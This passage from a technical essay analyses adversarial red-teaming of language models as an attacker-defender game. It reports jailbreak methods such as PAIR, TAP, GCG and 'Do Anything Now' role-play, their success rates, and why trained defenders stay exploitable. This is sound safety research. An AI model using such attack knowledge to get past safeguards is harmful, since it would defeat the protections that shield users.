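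They also found that a strategy can overfit to the abstract game. The standard algorithm resembles self-play, in that two strategies repeatedly adjust to each other. As the strategies approached an equilibrium of the abstract game, their exploitability in the real game first fell and then slowly rose. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) measured this rise in two abstractions, from a low of 277 to 305 in one and from 241 to 289 in the other, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on the same scale.

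The 2012 paper also presents a remedy that keeps the player's strategy within the abstraction but lets its opponent use the full game and play a best response at each step. This reduced exploitability to 93 and 61. The abstractions could already represent much better strategies, and most of the weakness had come from preparing against a limited opponent.

The remedy requires repeatedly computing a best response in the full game. Storing an unrestricted opponent's strategy would have taken 140 terabytes, so Johanson and colleagues computed it in pieces that needed about one gigabyte at a time. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to find the worst prompt of any kind after every update, which no one knows how to do.

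In direct play, the safer strategies lost to the more exploitable ones by 17 to 26 thousandths of a big blind per game. The more exploitable ones were equilibrium strategies of the abstract game, which can't lose, on average, to any other strategy within that game. Developers who compared the two only in matches would have kept the more exploitable one. Results against a shared opponent can also mislead. Two of the competition programs that Johanson and colleagues examined in 2011 lost 3 and 9 thousandths per game to the top-ranked program, but their exploitabilities were 135 and 399 thousandths.

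### An attacker network that is too small

Researchers limit poker players on purpose, but a neural network's size limits it anyway. In a GAN, the discriminator is again the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the generator must reproduce the real data exactly to withstand every possible discriminator. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what it takes to withstand discriminators with p parameters.

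Consider a generator that has memorized m real samples and outputs one of them at random each time. Arora and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no discriminator in the class can beat guessing by more than ε once

m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p / ε) / ε².

Here c is a constant and Δ bounds the size of the score. L limits how quickly the discriminator's output changes with its parameters, and L_φ how quickly the score changes with that output. Apart from the logarithm and constants, the number of samples needed is p/ε². The argument has three steps:

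1. **Take one discriminator.** Its average score on m random samples is probably close to its average on all the data. The probability of a gap larger than ε shrinks exponentially with mε²/Δ².
2. **Replace the class with a finite list.** A tiny change to the parameters barely changes the output, so a finite list of discriminators can stand in for all of them. The logarithm of the list's length is roughly p times a logarithmic factor.
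3. **Check the whole list at once.** When m is as large as the formula requires, the chance that even one discriminator on the list finds a gap is very small.

For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images. The variety in real data can be far larger, because it can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. More real samples don't help the discriminator, because it has too few parameters to use them.

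An unlimited discriminator could catch this generator by checking whether each sample is on the memorized list. For example, when the data follow a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and the memorized samples is log 2, its maximum. The generator therefore does as badly as possible against unlimited discriminators, even though it is almost perfect against small ones.

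The generator is also at an approximate equilibrium with a small discriminator that always answers "one half". The discriminator can gain at most ε by changing, and the generator can't gain anything because the discriminator's answer never varies. Developers could therefore prove that training had reached an approximate equilibrium and still know little about a larger attacker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly notes that a related theorem from this work concerns only the chosen game and doesn't prove that the game captures everything about the data.

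The numbers in the bound don't apply to chatbots. A language model attacker with 7 billion parameters has far more possible parameter settings than there are prompts of 2,048 tokens, so counting parameters can't show that it is unable to produce any particular prompt. The attacker is probably limited more by the rules of the game and by which attacks training happens to find.

### Readable and unreadable attacks

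Paulus and colleagues deliberately limit AdvGame to attacks in readable language. The penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the attacker's prompts close to ordinary text, which makes training easier. They suggest that developers can stop unreadable attacks with a separate filter that detects improbable text.

They then tested the trained defenders with three established attack methods that adapt to the model. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, and GCG produces unreadable prompts, which AdvGame excludes. The table shows attack success rates in percent on HarmBench's test set. The last column gives the rates for AdvGame's own trained attacker, which had ten attempts at each request.

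| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

Against the readable attacks on Qwen, AdvGame's defender failed 7.2 and 10.0 percent of the time, about a fifth to a quarter as often as Self-RedTeam's. Against GCG, it failed 25.3 percent of the time and Self-RedTeam's failed 23.4 percent. The two defenders also did about equally well against GCG on Llama. GCG has access to the model's weights, which PAIR and TAP don't need, so the attacks differ in more than readability. But that can't explain why AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam disappears, because both defenders faced the same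 attack.

Training did help against the excluded attacks, since the original Qwen model failed against them 61.6 percent of the time. But the ranking of the two methods didn't carry over. A developer who chose AdvGame for its results on readable attacks would have gotten a model that was much safer against those attacks but had no advantage against GCG.

Adding a filter for improbable text is sensible, but a guarantee for the whole system would then have to cover the filter too. The filter would need to stop every attack that the game leaves out, including prompts that are only slightly odd. The constraints in Self-RedTeam's appendix raise the same problem.

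### Attackers that settle on a few tactics

Even when the game allows an attack, the trained attacker may never try it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, researchers at Microsoft first trained the attacker alone, so that the defender wouldn't win too easily, and then alternated between updating the attacker and the defender. Both players' rewards levelled off after about 500 steps, and by then the attacker was relying on a narrow set of framings.

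The next table shows how defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B did after training against attackers of two sizes, again by attack success rate in percent.

| Attack | Original model | Trained against a 7B attacker | Trained against a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| "Do Anything Now" | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |

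The larger attacker produced a safer defender on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on the "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts. In a related experiment, results on these two tests varied by five or six points between training runs, so the small difference on the role-play prompts could easily be chance. The researchers think the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain why the defender struggled with role-play. If so, a stronger attacker helps mainly against the kinds of attack it uses.

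The researchers tried two ways to keep the attacker's wording varied. One slightly increased the diversity of attacks but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can vary its wording widely without changing its tactics, so they suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training the defender on jailbreaks from other sources.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks this narrowing across the rounds of one co-training run. The share of attacks framed as hypothetical questions rose from 16 to 56 percent in six rounds. In the last five of the 12 rounds, the defender ranked the preferred response above the rejected one in every training pair measured at the end of its update. Yet attacks succeeded 57 to 65 percent of the time near the end of training. This is a single run, and each defender update took only about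 12 steps, so longer defender training might have given a better result. The related *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) proposes a measure, Attack Diversity Retention, that compares the diversity of a trained attacker's prompts with that of the untrained attacker's. Developers could report this measure alongside attack success.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend in Self-RedTeam. Their trained attackers produced more diverse prompts than the original model did, and the original model assigned those prompts much lower probability than its own. But a few tactics can produce many different prompts, and Self-RedTeam's attacker still used five tactics almost exclusively.

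### Training against several attackers

Training against several attackers is an obvious way to cover more tactics, and researchers tried it on control policies before language models. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move while an adversary added disturbances to their actions. They illustrate the problem with using a single adversary by describing a robot that has to walk east in wind from the north or south. If the adversary always chooses a north wind, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind can then knock it over. A group of adversaries can represent a random choice between two strong, steady winds, which the usual adversary networks can't do.

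To test for this weakness, they swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, even though all the adversaries were of the same type. Robots trained against three adversaries remained robust after the swap. Anyone who has trained an attacker and a defender more than once can run this test with little extra work, and it can reveal a defender that is safe only against the attacker it trained with.

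Vinitsky and colleagues also changed the robots' mass and the friction, and the adversaries may not have been able to imitate these changes. The table shows the average reward, where higher is better.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Ant | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |

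The gain from training against several adversaries was large for one robot, modest for another and negligible for the third. In further tests on Hopper, robustness peaked at about three adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues kept total training fixed, so each adversary in a larger group trained less, which may explain the peak. They don't know why groups help. A group may come closer to an equilibrium in mixed strategies, or it may be more likely to include one strong adversary.

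Arora and colleagues trained five GAN generators against five discriminators and raised a standard score for image quality from 7.16 to 7.72. A single pair with about the same total number of parameters reached only 7.34, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. But the experiment also added generators, so it doesn't show how much the extra discriminators contributed.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) applies the idea to populations of attackers and defenders, mainly for code security but also for jailbreaks. Without a guard model to screen for harmful content, 36.0 percent of jailbreaks succeeded. A guard trained with a single attacker reduced this to 8.2 percent, and training with populations reduced it to 5.9 percent, with almost no change in how often the guard refused harmless requests. In a separate test, removing the two parts of the method that keep the population diverse cut its coverage from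 5.4 to 3.2 of six strategy dimensions and lowered performance by 1.2 points. This is consistent with broader coverage improving defence, although the gain is small for such a large difference in coverage. Adding more attackers of the same kind can't cover an attack that none of them can produce.

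## Where gradient training ends up

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when the game has one and includes the right attackers. Gradient training changes each player's weights in small steps, in the direction that most improves that player's payoff. When one network trains alone on a fixed loss, small enough steps keep lowering the loss until it levels off. In a game, each player's steps also change the other player's payoff, so one player's progress can undo the other's.

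### Circling the equilibrium

In the simplest example, one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither player can change the product alone.

The company with two filters was playing a version of this game. If it runs the cipher filter with probability p and the attacker uses ciphers with probability q, the number of attacks it blocks out of 100 is

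66 + 100(p − 0.6)(q − 0.4).

Apart from the scale, y is how far the company's probability is from its equilibrium value of 0.6, and x is how far the attacker's is from 0.4.

The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, their new positions are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

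x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore moves the players further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, so 1,000 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Smaller steps slow the drift but never reverse it. In the filter game, the probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits the distance but doesn't stop the circling.

Now suppose the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x and y′ = y + ηx′. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, so the players move around an ellipse, neither diverging nor converging to the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and the distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5 percent.

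Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, use this game to introduce several remedies, including the extragradient method. Each player takes a trial step, works out the slope at the trial position, and then applies that slope from where it started:

x′ = x − η(y + ηx) and y′ = y + η(x − ηy).

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 when η = 0.1. After 1,000 steps, about 0.7 percent of the original distance remains. With the same game and step size, the players can therefore diverge, circle endlessly or converge, depending only on how they update.

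Cycling may also affect language models. Yu and colleagues described defenders that forget how to handle earlier attacks. Cycling would produce this kind of forgetting, but networks can also forget for other reasons.

### The average policy and the last policy

Cycling harms the average policy much less than the final policy. Suppose the company's probability p goes from 0.4 up to 0.8 and back in each cycle. If training stops when p is 0.4, the company can guarantee blocking only 54 attacks in 100. But p averages 0.6 over the cycle, so a company that saved every version and picked one at random for each message would block 66 attacks in 100, whichever disguise the attacker used.

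Game theorists have a general version of this result. A player's regret is how much better it would have done, on average, with the best single policy in hindsight. Suppose neither player's regret exceeds ε, and let u be the defender's average payoff during training.

1. The attacker's regret is at most ε, so no single attacker could have held the defender's past policies to an average below u − ε. A random choice among those policies therefore guarantees at least u − ε.
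2. The defender's regret is at most ε, and an equilibrium policy would have averaged at least the value V. Hence u is at least V − ε.
3. Together, these show that the random choice guarantees at least V − 2ε.

A convergence theorem about the average policy doesn't cover a chatbot built from the last set of weights. Balcan and colleagues cite Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, who showed that players using a standard family of low-regret methods can keep cycling instead of converging. The regret condition is also hard for neural networks to meet, since each player has to do nearly as well as the best fixed network in its class, and gradient training doesn't ensure that.

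Averaging the weights of the saved versions isn't a substitute for choosing among them. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging those two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, and the network then returns 0 for every input. Averaging is safer when the versions are very similar, because a network's output changes almost linearly with small changes in its weights. But it offers no guarantee, and in AdvGame it helped with one training method and hurt with another.

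### How adversarial training misses a robust equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues studied a linear game that has an equilibrium with a robust classifier, but standard adversarial training never converges to that equilibrium. The classifier is simple enough that they could work out exactly why.

The classifier's label is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weighted total, and its loss on one example is

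max(0, 1 − label × total),

plus a penalty on large weights. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its average, μ for the label +1 and −μ for the label −1, is no larger in size than ε, the most the attacker can shift it.

The attacker's best response is to shift every feature with a nonzero weight by the full ε, which starts the cycle of attack and retraining described earlier.

This can do harm unless the weights on non-robust features shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that they don't when the data contain one robust feature that is right with probability p and many weak features with averages below ε/2. The result also requires the strong penalty on weights mentioned earlier and a p that is not too close to 1. Each weak feature carries little information about the shifted data, but together they carry enough that retraining always gives them a substantial share of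 the weight.

At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly μ, less than the full ε, so that the feature's average is zero for both labels. The feature is then useless, so the classifier gives it no weight, and the attacker has nothing to gain from a different shift. Adversarial training can't find this equilibrium because its attacker always uses the full ε, which moves the average past zero and makes the feature informative again with the opposite sign.

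Balcan and colleagues compared adversarial training with a method they call optimal adversarial training, which puts the formula for the best attack into the loss before training begins:

max(0, 1 − label × total + ε × sum of the sizes of the weights).

The classifier now incurs a penalty of ε for each unit of weight, while a non-robust feature brings an average benefit of at most ε. This method provably gives every non-robust feature a weight of exactly zero.

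One experiment compared adversarial training with optimal adversarial training on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and a robust feature that was right 70 percent of the time. The weak features had averages of 0.01, and the attacker could shift them by 0.02. Adversarial training produced a classifier that labelled every unaltered example correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero, meaning that the attacker could change its answer on every example. Optimal adversarial training produced one that was 70 percent accurate with or without an attack. A developer who looked only at accuracy on unaltered examples would have chosen the vulnerable classifier.

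The results were similar for linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80 percent with optimal adversarial training and 20 percent with the standard method. The gap depended on how many gradient steps the classifier took against each attack. With one step, the two methods did about equally well. The standard method's robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

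Balcan and colleagues found the similarity at one step surprising, but it arises because, right after the attacker responds, the loss on the attacked data has the same slope as the optimal method's loss. The slopes differ only once the classifier has moved and the attack is out of date. This is a reason to prefer methods that refresh the attack often over those that retrain a defender for a long time on a fixed set of attacks. But for a chatbot, no formula gives the best attack, so even a fresh attack may be far from a best response.

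### How training can destabilize a controller

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in control, where a controller tries to keep a system near a target while an adversary disturbs it. They studied linear-quadratic systems, a standard case in which the system's state changes linearly and the objective is quadratic. In these games, any point where both players' gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so training can't converge to a point that isn't one. However, training can still make the system unstable before reaching an equilibrium.

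In their main example, the state is a single number s, its distance from the target. The controller's policy is a number K and the adversary's is a number L. At each moment, the state is multiplied by

2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L,

and the controller's cost is

(1 + K² − 2.07L²) × s².

The system is stable if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The L² term is negative because the game penalizes the adversary for its effort, and that penalty counts as a gain for the controller. At the equilibrium, K is about −5.50, L is about 0.88 and the multiplier is 0.36.

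Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and no disturbance. The multiplier is 0.63, so the system looks stable. But when the adversary trains against this controller, it raises L until the multiplier reaches 1, at about L = 2.5. The state then never returns to the target, the total cost becomes infinite and training can't continue.

A better controller can fail as well. With K = −6.6, the system stays stable under the worst disturbance, and the adversary's best response is an L of about −2.56. If the controller then trains for long enough against that fixed adversary, the controller itself makes the system unstable. The adversary's effort term, which is subtracted from the controller's cost, is about 13.6, so the cost turns negative once K² falls below 12.6. Below that point, letting the state grow lowers the cost further, because the subtracted term grows with the state. Destabilizing the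 system is therefore the controller's best response to this fixed adversary.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a more careful schedule converges to the equilibrium, as long as the first controller already keeps the system stable under the worst disturbance. In this schedule, the adversary trains all the way to its best response before each small step by the controller. In simulations, training both players at the same time also often converged from such a start, although some schedules with several adversary steps per controller step failed.

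Zhang and colleagues find a suitable starting point by first training the controller to reduce a standard measure of how strongly it amplifies disturbances. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to start with a defender that already copes with the worst attack, but training is supposed to produce such a defender.

### What a stable stopping point proves

When training does settle, neither player's gradient is moving its weights. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, distinguish two kinds of point where this can happen. Let f be the defender's loss, x the defender's weights and y the attacker's weights. The defender tries to lower f and the attacker tries to raise it.

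At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by making a small change to its own weights while the other stays put. Jin and colleagues consider this the wrong test for adversarial training, where the attacker responds to a finished defender. They propose the local minimax point instead. The attacker still can't gain from a small change, but the defender only has to be unable to gain once the attacker has made a small adjustment in reply. In symbols, for every sufficiently small distance δ and all x and y within δ of the stopping point (x₀, y₀),

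f(x₀, y) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ max f(x, y′),

where the maximum is over attackers y′ within a distance h(δ) of y₀, and h(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does.

Their example is f = −x² + 5xy − y², with both players at zero. If the attacker stays at zero, the defender can lower its loss by moving in either direction, so the point isn't a local Nash equilibrium. But if the defender moves to x, the attacker can reply with y = x and raise the loss to 3x². The defender is therefore better off staying at zero, which makes the point a local minimax point.

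Gradient training can also settle at a point that is neither. Take f = 2x² + 5xy + y², again with both players at zero. When x is zero, the loss is y², so zero is the attacker's worst position, and it would gain by moving any distance in either direction. Yet simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 bring both players back to this point, with the distance shrinking by about 1.5 percent per step on average. If the attacker moves up a little, the defender moves down, which reverses the attacker's slope and brings it back.

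According to Jin and colleagues, earlier papers by Mazumdar and Ratliff and by Daskalakis and Panageas showed that gradient training can be stable at points that aren't Nash equilibria. Their own theorem partly remedies this by showing that if the attacker learns much faster than the defender, every stable stopping point is a local minimax point, apart from some degenerate cases. In the example above, training moves away from zero if the attacker's steps are more than twice as large as the defender's.

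The problem also occurs in real networks. In 2020, Berard and colleagues reported evidence that GANs often settle where the generator could still lower its loss by moving in some directions, even though the GANs produce excellent images. That fits Farnia and Ozdaglar's test, in which trained generators quickly improved their payoff once the researchers froze the discriminator.

A flat payoff curve is even weaker evidence of equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give f = sin(x + y) as a game with no local or global Nash equilibrium. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of equal size, whatever one adds to x, the other subtracts from y. The sum x + y never changes, so the payoff stays constant while both players' weights drift forever. On a chart of the payoff, this would look like convergence. Wen and colleagues took a steady attack success rate as a sign that MAGIC had reached an equilibrium,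 but a steady rate can't rule out such drift.

Even a true local equilibrium may be unsafe. Suppose a single number controls how heavily an attacker disguises its requests. Against the trained defender, attacks succeed 2 percent of the time when the number is 1, and slightly less often just above or below 1. They almost never succeed at 4, but they succeed 90 percent of the time at 8. An attacker that starts near 1 and changes in small steps stays there, because moving away from 1 lowers its success rate. The defender never encounters the attacks at 8, so it isn't trained to resist them.

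The developers would measure an attack success rate of 2 percent, and the pair could meet both local definitions, but the Self-RedTeam theorem wouldn't apply because it requires a global equilibrium. The local definitions also measure distance in weights, and nobody knows which prompts an attacker would write after a small change to its weights. A locally optimal defender therefore isn't necessarily safe against all prompts that resemble those in training.

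### Why no general method is likely to work

A better algorithm might avoid some of these failures, but theorists have strong evidence that no fast algorithm works for every game. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) study how hard it is to find a pair of policies where neither player can gain ε or more by moving its policy a distance of at most δ. The difficulty depends on G and L, the bounds on how quickly the payoff and its slope change, respectively.

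- If δ is less than ε/G, every pair qualifies, because the payoff can't change by ε over such a short distance.
- If δ is less than √(2ε/L), a qualifying pair always exists, but it may be hard to find.
- If δ is about as large as the whole range of choices, there may be no such pair. Deciding whether there is one is NP-hard, even for some fixed error that doesn't shrink as the problem grows.

With G = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, every attacker-defender pair counts as a local equilibrium for distances below 0.01, and a local equilibrium always exists for distances below about 0.14. The safety theorems require an equilibrium over larger distances, which this existence guarantee does not cover.

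For the second case, the main result is a proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. In the standard example, one end of a path through an exponentially large network is known, and the task is to find another end. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game that isn't zero-sum is equally hard. Most researchers consider a fast method for finding local equilibria very unlikely, because it would give a fast way to solve every problem in PPAD.

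They also prove, without that assumption, that any method that learns about the game only by querying the payoff and its gradient at chosen points may need a number of queries exponential in 1/ε, L, G or the number of variables. With a single player, gradient descent needs only a number proportional to L/ε.

These proofs rely on joint constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may choose. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended the hardness results even to payoffs that are linear in each player's choice, when the two players face different constraints. But an attacker's weights don't normally limit the weights a defender may have, so it remained possible that games between networks were easier.

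Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) ruled this out in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, which proves the same hardness for players who choose independently. Earlier proofs used the joint constraint to keep the two players' choices almost equal. Keeping them almost equal is difficult without that constraint in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by copying the other, the other gains by moving away.

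Their proof instead encodes a logic circuit in the gaps between the players' variables. Any local equilibrium then solves one of two PPAD-hard problems. If every gate works, it solves a circuit problem. If a gate fails, the players' variables at that gate must be almost equal, which solves a second problem encoded there.

The proof also helps explain the circling. Gradient descent on a single loss always lowers that loss. Bernasconi and Castiglioni conclude that gradient training in games has, in general, no quantity that always decreases, so nothing stops it from returning to where it started.

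Other results followed within months. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved the exponential lower bound on queries for independent players. The bound applies even to finding a point where neither player can expect to gain more than ε, judging by the slope of its payoff, which is a weaker condition than either kind of local optimum. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extended PPAD-hardness to quadratic payoffs, which are among the simplest nonlinear payoffs.

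The problem stays hard to solve to high precision even when each player controls a single number. For this case, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic method needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed error. Making the answer 100 times more precise requires at least about ten times as many queries. This increase is manageable, and with so few variables the difficulty matters only at very high precision.

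These results all concern the worst case, and theorists built the hard games for the proofs. Gradient descent trains large networks well even though the general problem of minimizing such losses is intractable, so games between networks may also be easier than the worst case. The result for team games also leaves open whether a rough approximation is easier to find than a precise one. But developers can't cite a general theorem that gradient training finds even a local equilibrium efficiently, because no such theorem is likely to exist. They have to show that their own game has some structure that makes it easier.

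### When gradient training does reach an equilibrium

A convergence result doesn't always mean that training reaches an equilibrium. For example, *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) analyses a game between an attack network and a defence network. Its convergence result describes how the loss under attack behaves as the amount of training data grows, but doesn't show that alternating gradient steps would find the solution.

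Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis do prove that gradient training reaches a global Nash equilibrium between two neural networks, under strict conditions. Their theorem relies on hidden convexity, which means that the game is well behaved as a function of the networks' outputs even though it isn't as a function of their weights. If F and G are the outputs of the two networks, and the first player wants a low payoff, the payoff has the form

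(penalty on F) + (interaction of F and G) − (penalty on G).

Both penalties must be strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least as sharply as a bowl of some fixed shape. The interaction must be bilinear, like the product xy. Adding such penalties to the xy game would make alternating steps spiral inwards.

The networks have one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. They start from random Gaussian weights of limited size and take turns updating. The proof has three main steps.

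1. **Rule out false stopping points.** Suppose each network can adjust its outputs on all the training inputs independently by changing its weights. Hidden convexity then implies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for both players, which says that a player's gradient can be small only if its payoff is close to the best it can get against the current opponent. Every point where both gradients vanish is therefore a global equilibrium.
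2. **Start in a good region.** A wide enough network with random weights very probably has this ability to adjust its outputs, and keeps it as long as its weights stay within a certain distance of where they started.
3. **Stay in that region.** The steps shrink geometrically, so their total length is finite. If the network is wide enough, that total is less than the distance allowed, and training converges before it can leave the region.

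The distance to the equilibrium then shrinks exponentially. It also matters that the players take turns. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite games with hidden convexity in which simultaneous steps diverge.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem covers networks whose hidden layer has at least about n³/d units, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each input. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seed prompts. If a network represented each prompt with 5,000 numbers, the formula would give about 3.5 billion hidden units for each player. A layer of a typical language model has thousands or tens of thousands. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare their n³ with results for a single network, where the required width grows only in proportion to n. Narrower networks may also converge, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

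Language-model training differs from the theorem's setting in most other ways too.

| | In the theorem | In language-model red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer | Dozens of layers |
| Starting weights | Random | Those of an already trained language model |
| Inputs | A fixed dataset for each player | The defender reads what the attacker has just written |
| Gradients | Exact | Estimates from sampled text |
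| Updates | Players take turns | Depends on the method, and some share weights between the roles |

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis regard depth as the main gap between their theorem and common practice, and taking turns as the least serious. For language models, the inputs may be an even bigger problem, because the proof needs networks that can adjust each output independently. A game that includes every possible prompt has far more outputs than a language model has weights, so no language model can meet that condition. The payoff does have some of the hidden structure the proof also needs, since it is bilinear in the two players' probabilities and the penalty for moving away from a reference model adds curvature.

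With a wide enough network, developers could instead apply the theorem to a fixed list of prompts. The equilibrium would then cover only the defender's answers to those prompts, and the theorem would provide no guarantee for prompts written later.

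## Measuring how exploitable a trained defender is

No general theorem shows that training brings an attacker and a defender to an equilibrium, so developers have to measure how far their defender is from one. The usual measure is exploitability, the amount by which a best-responding attacker can push the defender's payoff below the value of the game. Researchers can calculate it exactly for some games, including a version of poker, but for games as large as Go they have to train an attacker and see how much it lowers the defender's payoff.

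### Exploitability and the duality gap

In a game with value V, the exploitability of a defender policy D is

e(D) = V − min over A of v(D, A).

The exploitability of a defender D is zero if D guarantees the value of the game and positive otherwise. A company that runs its cipher filter 80 percent of the time instead of 60 has an exploitability of 8, because it blocks only 58 attacks instead of 66 against an attacker who always uses role-play. The attacker's exploitability is how far the company can raise the number of blocked attacks above 66. If the attacker uses ciphers half the time instead of 40 percent, a company that always runs the cipher filter blocks 70 attacks, so the attacker's exploitability is 4.

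The sum of the two is the duality gap:

gap(D, A) = max over D′ of v(D′, A) − min over A′ of v(D, A′).

In the example, the gap is 70 − 58 = 12. The value of the game cancels out, so researchers can use the gap when they don't know the value, as is usual with GANs. For a GAN, the gap is the highest score any discriminator could get against the trained generator, minus the lowest score the trained discriminator could get against any generator. When Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, they were estimating the generator's part of this gap.

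An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. The gap and the defender's exploitability are then both at most 2ε. Conversely, any pair with a gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium.

The gap has drawbacks as a measure of safety. It can fall because the attacker has become harder to beat, while the defender is as exploitable as before. If no pair of single networks is an equilibrium, the gap can't reach zero. For example, in the game where a small network can block attack A or attack B but not both, the gap is 1 for every pair.

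The gap also depends on which opponents the maximum covers. When the generator that memorized its training images is paired with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, the gap is close to zero if the maximum covers only small discriminators, but it can be log 4, or about 1.39, if the maximum covers all discriminators.

Some papers report the whole gap as exploitability, and others report half of it, which is the average over the two roles. Figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same formula.

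### How to run the test

To estimate a trained defender's exploitability, developers can take these steps:

1. Freeze the defender in the form that users will meet, with the same sampling settings and filters.
2. Train new attackers against it and reward them only for lowering the defender's payoff. Start from several different points, since any one run may get stuck.
3. Pick the strongest attacker and measure it again in fresh games. The best of many noisy results is partly luck, and the second measurement removes that bias.
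4. Report the defender's payoff against that attacker and the computing power it took to find it.

Testing the defender against the attacker from its original training can't replace testing it against new ones. Suppose the attacker in the filter game has reached its equilibrium mixture and uses ciphers 40 percent of the time. The company then blocks an average of 66 attacks whatever it does. It could drift until it ran the cipher filter every time, and the training curve would stay flat at 66. But an attacker who switched to role-play would then cut the payoff to 50, so the exploitability would be 16.

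A high success rate against the training partner is no better as evidence if that partner has become weaker, as MAGIC's attacker did.

Even a newly trained attacker gives only one side of the answer. For every attacker A, v(D, A) is at least as high as the defender's payoff against the best response, so

V − v(D, A) ≤ e(D).

A successful attack establishes a lower bound on the defender's exploitability, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better attacker.

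Average attack success rates can also be far below exploitability. In the basic Self-RedTeam game, a single prompt that always draws an unsafe response makes the defender's exploitability 1, because the game's value is 0 and the attacker can use that prompt to hold the defender to −1. A benchmark average fits a different game, in which the harmful request is chosen at random and the attacker chooses only how to disguise it.

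### Poker, where the best response is exact

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a near-equilibrium strategy for the whole game. They first published the result in 2015 and describe the method in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). Earlier programs had solved simplified versions of the game, but their program, Cepheus, covers all 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decisions a player could face.

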